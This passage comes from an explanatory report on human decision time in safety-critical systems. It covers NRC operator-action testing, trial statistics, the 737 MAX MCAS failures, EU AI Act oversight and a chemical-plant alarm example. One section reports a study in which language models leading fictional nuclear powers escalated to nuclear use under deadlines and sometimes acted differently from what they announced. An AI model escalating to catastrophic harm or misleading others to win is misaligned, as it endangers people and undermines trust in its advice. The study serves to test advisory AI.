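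The optimistic argument is most plausible for long-range nuclear missiles, because software cannot make a missile already in flight arrive sooner. It is weaker for drones and cyberattacks, where planning and coordination take up more of the attacker's time. Even for missiles, an opponent could respond to better warning by moving its launchers closer.

The premise that AI speeds up the checking is also uncertain. People have to check the AI's conclusion, and no one can train or test a warning system on real nuclear attacks between major powers. If an AI system raises more false alarms, checking them could use up the minutes it saves.

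According to the targeting guidance described by Bloomberg, AI is expected to shorten the time between detecting a target and firing, and to increase the tempo of operations. This is evidence against the premise that leaders will get the saved time, but it concerns conventional attacks, so it does not show what would happen to a president's nuclear decision. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites James Johnson's similar argument that AI could compress decision times and undermine the signals on which deterrence depends. Neither side of the dispute has measurements of leaders' decision time before and after a rival adopted AI.

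An agreement could help if it limited actions that shorten warning time, such as moving missiles closer or connecting warning systems directly to launchers. A promise to keep a human in control would not change the entries in the table.

### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, tested how language models behave when a crisis has a deadline. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played once against itself, making 21 games. Nine games had no stated deadline and could last up to 40 turns. The scenarios for the other twelve set a time limit, such as 12 or 20 turns.

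Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne gave each action a score, which the models did not see. Nuclear threats and posturing scored 125, using tactical nuclear weapons scored 450 and all-out war scored 1,000. The program also randomly raised some nuclear actions by one to three steps to simulate accidents.

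The table leaves out games that a model played against itself.

| Model | Wins without a deadline | Wins with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 |

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour the most. The median of its highest action in each game rose from 175 to 900, and it used tactical nuclear weapons in every game, up from 17%. Claude reached about 850, a threat of strategic nuclear attack, with or without a deadline.

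Opponents often failed to anticipate the change. In one game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted a conventional attack for the next turn. GPT-5.2 instead chose a large nuclear campaign, which was so near the top of the escalation ladder that the accident rule turned it into all-out war. An accident also caused GPT-5.2's other all-out attack, and only Gemini chose one deliberately.

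These results come from few games. If the deadline made no difference and the games were independent, a gap at least as large as that between GPT-5.2's 0 wins in 4 games and 6 in 8 would arise by chance about 6% of the time. The change in its use of nuclear weapons is harder to attribute to chance. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, including one about the survival of a regime, and acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from the effect of the scenario.

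Deadlines in these games were also measured in turns. The experiment tested what the models do when they know the game will end. It did not test whether haste makes them less accurate, because they had as long to compute each move as before. The drone-operator experiment did limit the time people had for each decision.

The game's rules may explain much of the escalation. The side that took the more aggressive action generally gained territory, and the side with more territory at the deadline won. A player about to lose on the last turn therefore had little to lose by gambling. If losing territory does a real country 1 unit of harm and nuclear war does 100, a gamble with a 30% chance of victory and a 70% chance of nuclear war has an expected harm of 70 units, far worse than accepting defeat. In a game that records only who won, the same gamble is attractive because it offers a 30% chance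 of winning instead of none.

Payne had no human players for comparison, and newer models may behave differently. He notes that no one proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, but he expects AI to have a growing role in advising on urgent ones. The results are a good reason to test advisory models both with and without a deadline, since GPT-5.2 would have seemed cautious in the open-ended games alone. A cleaner experiment would run the same scenario with and without a deadline and count nuclear war as a loss for both sides.

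## Testing whether the system decides in time

A designer may calculate that a person should have enough time to act but misjudge how people respond. The US nuclear industry has a procedure for checking such calculations before a plant relies on its operators. Other fields can use the same steps, but they also need many more trials when decisions take seconds.

### Feasible and reliable actions

During a fire at a nuclear power station, operators may have to leave the control room and work equipment by hand, for instance by turning a valve wheel, to shut the reactor down and keep it cooled. The NRC's *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions* (NUREG-1852, 2007) explains how the regulator's staff can judge whether a plant may rely on such an action. An action is *feasible* if a crew can complete it in the time available. It is *reliable* if different crews can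 do so repeatedly under varying conditions. A crew that succeeds once in three attempts has shown that the action is feasible but not that it is reliable.

The plant's analysis has four steps:

1. Calculate the time available, allowing for differences in how fast a fire spreads and how soon the detectors respond.
2. Estimate how long a crew needs to diagnose the problem, reach the equipment and carry out the action, and check the estimate in a timed trial.
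3. Compare the two times.
4. Add time for delays that the trial could not reproduce and for differences between crews, and check that the total still fits.

The NRC measures the time available up to the moment of harm, so the time required includes carrying out the action. In the braking example, the time available instead ends at the last moment the action can start. This shortens both times equally, so the margin is unchanged.

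Suppose a fire will disable a pump 40 minutes after the first alarm. In a trial, the crew takes 20 minutes: 6 to diagnose the problem, 5 to collect its equipment, 4 to reach the valve and 5 to open it. Adding 3 minutes for a jammed door, 5 for smoke and 6 for a slower crew brings the total to 34 minutes, which leaves 6 to spare. If the same operator must then open a second valve, both actions have to go on one timeline, because the second cannot begin until the first is finished.

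In 2004, after a search found no suitable data, the NRC asked a panel of experts how much time to add to the time a crew took in a trial. The aim was high confidence in a low failure rate, for example 95% confidence that a crew would fail no more than 1% of the time, although the panel thought exact targets were impractical. The experts' estimates suggested doubling the trial time, so an action that took 15 minutes would need 30 minutes available. The NRC published the exercise as an illustration and does not require doubling.

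Whether doubling the response time measured in a trial allows enough time depends on how much response times vary. If the measured time is typical and response times are log-normal, doubling it leaves about 1% of responses late when the standard deviation of the log times is 0.3, 4% when it is 0.4, and 8% when it is 0.5. A single trial cannot show how much times vary, and the crew that took part may have been unusually fast.

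### Timed trials with real crews

The NRC wants a trial to run from the first sign of the fire to the end of the action, with the control room taking part. The plant should pick an established crew at random, without favouring one that has just finished training, and leave the tools where they normally are. People who would usually be on the far side of the site should start from there. If the job might require breathing apparatus, the crew should wear it and try to communicate through it.

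Plants add this time partly because they cannot safely fill a corridor with smoke for a test. The more realistic the trial, the less time they have to add. *Post-Fire Safe Shutdown Operator Manual Actions*, one plant's review based on this guidance, includes photographs of the equipment and an estimate of how quickly the smoke detectors would respond.

An attachment to the NRC's standard review plan sets a more demanding test for operator actions that a plant's safety analysis depends on. The plant calculates the times, and a separate group then checks them by other methods. All the plant's crews perform the action in real time on a full simulator, and the plant monitors their performance in later years. NRC's *Standard Review Plan for the Review of Safety Analysis Reports* lists this December 2016 version as the latest.

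The simulator results must meet two conditions. The crews' average time must not exceed the earlier estimate, and each crew's time plus the margin must be less than the time available. Suppose the estimate is 12 minutes, the margin 5 and the time available 20. Four crews take 8, 9, 10 and 16 minutes. Their average of 10.75 minutes meets the first condition, but the slowest crew needs 21 minutes with the margin, so the design fails. The plant must then change the design, and should consider automation if no manual solution works.

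One acceptable margin is the longest time a crew would need to recover from a single plausible mistake. The NRC looks more closely at any action with a margin of less than 30 minutes and expects at least two methods of checking it. A US engineering standard, ANS's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2019), also covers how plants should validate and track such time limits.

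These procedures suit actions that take minutes or hours. NUREG-1852 acknowledges that a yes-or-no analysis may be impossible when time is short and the action is complicated, because the outcome varies too much. In those cases, an assessor has to estimate the probability of a late response.

### How many trials are enough

If each response has a probability p of being late, the chance of seeing no late response in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate still compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence:

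p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, none late | The true rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 | 1.0% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

If none of n responses is late, the true rate of late responses could be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, which is 5% for 60 trials. If one of the 60 is late, the rate could be as high as 7.7%, and showing that it is below 1% would take 473 trials in total, with no other late responses.

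The tester has to count every trial. A team that decides late 5% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 60 trials without a late decision, but if it can run the set of 60 five times and report only the best set, the chance rises to 21%.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose six crews perform ten trials each and no trial is late. If each crew is either always in time or always late, the 60 trials are equivalent to only six independent ones, and the result is compatible with up to 39% of crews being late. If trials within a crew are less similar (a correlation of 0.2), the 60 trials are equivalent to about 21 independent ones, and the result is compatible with a late rate of up to about 13%.

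Testing against a shorter deadline can reveal more from the same number of trials. Suppose people have 10 minutes to respond, but the tester requires a response within 7, and all 60 trials succeed. With 95% confidence, at most 4.9% of responses would take longer than 7 minutes. If response times are log-normal with a log-spread of 0.5, this implies that at most about 0.9% would take longer than 10. The gain depends on the assumed curve, and it disappears if the slow cases have a different cause, such as an operator who never hears the alarm.

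### What to measure

Average response times often leave out people who never respond. If 18 of 20 operators respond after 5 minutes on average and the other two never respond, the average doesn't show the 10% failure rate. A test report should therefore list every response time and count missing responses as failures.

Testers should also count wrong decisions and late decisions separately at each time limit. The results below are invented, for a test in which people had to stop a machine in 100 dangerous situations and leave it running in 100 harmless ones.

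| Time limit | Danger stopped | Wrongly left running | Decision too late | Harmless situation stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 60 | 10 | 30 | 12 |
| 10 s | 84 | 8 | 8 | 10 |
| 20 s | 91 | 8 | 1 | 9 |

Giving people 10 seconds instead of 5 prevents most of the late decisions. Giving them 20 seconds prevents most of the rest, but they still wrongly leave the machine running in 8 dangerous situations. More time would probably help little, so the designer should look for a fault in the display or the training.

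Overreliance is hard to measure because it shows only when the AI system is wrong, and a good system seldom is. If a system errs in 2% of cases, 500 ordinary trials will contain only about 10 errors. Testers can add wrong recommendations deliberately, as Rastogi and colleagues did with their predictions of students' results. But if a quarter of the advice is wrong, people will learn to distrust it and will look more careful than they would be at work. Scattering a few planted errors through weeks of simulator training would give a better estimate.

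Practice distorts results in a similar way. Drivers were one second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so testers should report each person's first trial separately.

Testing one fault at a time can make a system look much safer than it is. Suppose an alarm fails in 1% of emergencies and its backup also fails in 1%. If the failures are independent, the two fail together once in 10,000 emergencies. If a tenth of the alarm's failures come from power cuts that also disable the backup, the two fail together about 11 times as often.

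The NRC therefore asks plants to include shared failures in simulator trials. For staffing, it advises looking for the most demanding period, such as an accident during which displays also fail, with the minimum crew on duty and no extra staff yet on site. The NRC warns that a heavily loaded crew may do everything on time yet have no capacity for one more complication. Testers can check for this by adding a complication to the trial.

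### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing tested how pilots would respond to a fault but left out most of the warnings that would come with it. On the 737 MAX, a system called MCAS moved the tail stabiliser to push the nose down when a sensor indicated that the wing was meeting the air at too steep an angle. A false reading could activate MCAS in normal flight.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) describes how Boeing assessed that danger. Boeing assumed pilots would readily recognise a false activation, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow a memorised procedure. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. Partly because of them, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic".

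A requirement to respond "immediately" is hard to test because it sets no time limit. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that federal guidance assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, and that one Boeing test pilot had needed more than ten in a simulator. A single slow response among a few trials is strong evidence that slow responses are not rare.

In the simulator tests that the NTSB reviewed, Boeing moved the stabiliser as MCAS would, without simulating the sensor fault that could cause the movement. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turning, felt the controls grow heavier and saw the nose drop. The crews of the two aircraft that crashed also faced a control column shaking to warn of a stall and alerts that the captain's and first officer's airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

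Lion Air flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Its left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right, which falsely activated MCAS, software that automatically pushes the nose down. The first activation lasted 10 seconds, and the crew countered it, but MCAS could start again 5 seconds after the pilots stopped adjusting the stabiliser. It pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the last six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the final few.

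A different crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault on its previous flight. After several activations, the captain switched off the stabiliser's electric motor, and the crew adjusted the stabiliser by hand for the rest of the flight. In the NRC's terms, this showed that the response was feasible, but the next flight showed that it was not reliable.

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Flight data suggest that the crew switched off the stabiliser motor soon after MCAS activated for the second time. The stabiliser was still pushing the nose down, and the pilots had to keep pulling on the controls. About half a minute before impact, the motor was apparently on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. A test that measured only how quickly the pilots switched off the motor would have counted this as a success, so the tester also has to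 check that the crew regains control.

The NTSB made seven recommendations to the FAA. It asked the FAA to have Boeing reassess the 737 MAX, taking into account every alert that could accompany a fault, and to have makers of other airliners do the same wherever they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly. It also asked the FAA to notify foreign regulators, develop better methods for testing assumptions about pilots, and write those methods into its rules. The last two recommendations called for standards for cockpit systems that show pilots which action matters most, and a requirement to install such systems. AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019) quotes NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt as saying that the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA assumed.

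Testing pilots with all the alerts would probably have revealed the problem, though pilots who expect a fault in a simulator may respond faster than a surprised crew. In May 2025, Neogi, Graydon and colleagues reported in *Enabling Novel Collaborative Control Paradigms between Humans and Machines* that the aviation industry still had no well-established document on how to validate assumptions about how pilots will respond, although an industry committee had begun drafting reports.

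### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice when it isn't working properly, and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse that output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe state. The article also mentions the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

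Article 14 does not apply yet. Most rules for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026 or August 2027, according to the European Commission's November 2025 proposal to delay them. William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025) sets out the proposed dates, and The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the delay became law on 27 July 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and the control of electricity supplies, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Cars and aircraft remain mostly under separate legislation.

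The article sets no response time, so a provider could install a working stop button that is useless in an emergency. Suppose an AI system controls the pressure in a gas network, and a wrong command causes damage after 40 seconds. If the operator takes a median of 30 seconds to recognise the mistake and press the button, with a log-spread of 0.5, the operator will be too late in 28% of cases. The stop may then take a few more seconds to work.

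A provider might reply that Article 14 requires only proportionate measures, and that no person can supervise every action of a fast system. Those are good reasons to add automatic limits and let people decide in advance when the system may run. But the button is meant to prevent harm, and in this example an operator who presses it after 50 seconds prevents none, so it shouldn't count as protection. The requirement that oversight be effective gives an assessor good reason to ask for timed trials.

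### Reviewing a chemical-plant alarm

Suppose an alarm at a chemical plant sounds when a reactor loses its cooling. An operator has 10 minutes to start shutting off the feed of chemicals. The median response time is 4 minutes by day and 7 at night, when one person works alone and is often outside on an inspection round. The manager points out that the average of the two medians, 5.5 minutes, leaves 4.5 minutes to spare.

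With a log-spread of 0.5, however, the operator would be too late in 3.3% of cases by day and 24% at night.

An assessor should first check whether the 10 minutes include the time needed to carry out the action. Fire Engineering's *Human Reliability Quantification in Severe Nuclear Accidents* uses the same log-normal formula but subtracts that time from the time available. If the reactor overheats after 10 minutes and shutting off the feed takes 2, the operator has only 8 minutes to respond and will be late on 39% of nights. The figures below apply if the manager has already made this subtraction.

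Suppose the plant's managers want no more than 1% of responses to be late. They could make the alarm more sensitive, so that it sounds 3 minutes earlier, or add a second operator at night, which would cut the median to 4 minutes. They could also install a valve that automatically halves the feed when the alarm sounds. The reaction would then heat up more slowly, and the operator would have 25 minutes to decide whether to shut off the feed completely.

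| Change | Too late by day | Too late at night |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3% | 24% |
| Earlier alarm | 0.9% | 11% |
| Second operator at night | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Earlier alarm and second operator | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Automatic cut in the feed | 0.01% | 0.5% |

The automatic cut does best and needs no extra staff. A false alarm would reduce production somewhat, but the operator could restore the feed within minutes, so the loss would be much smaller than from a needless shutdown.

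The result depends on how reliably the valve works. If it fails in 1% of emergencies, the operator again has only 10 minutes in those cases, and the share of late responses at night rises to 0.8%, which is still acceptable. But if one in ten cooling failures comes from a power cut that also disables the valve, the share rises to 2.9%. A spring that moves the valve to the half-feed position when the power fails would remove that weakness.

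Before accepting the design, the assessor should demand:

1. A calculation of the 10 and 25 minutes for the most reactive batch and the hottest weather.
2. Unannounced timed trials with every night crew, in which the operator starts at the far end of the inspection round, with all times and missing responses reported.
3. Tests of the automatic valve with the main power off.
4. A record of how often the alarm sounds falsely and whether operators have begun to ignore it.
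5. A plan to log responses to real alarms and repeat the trials when staffing, equipment or procedures change.

Sixty night trials without a late response would still be compatible with a true late-response rate of almost 5%, so the assessor also needs the individual response times to check the assumed spread. If the log-spread at night were 0.7 instead of 0.5, the operator would be late in 3.4% of cases even with the automatic cut. Until the plant has this evidence, it could keep a second operator on duty at night.
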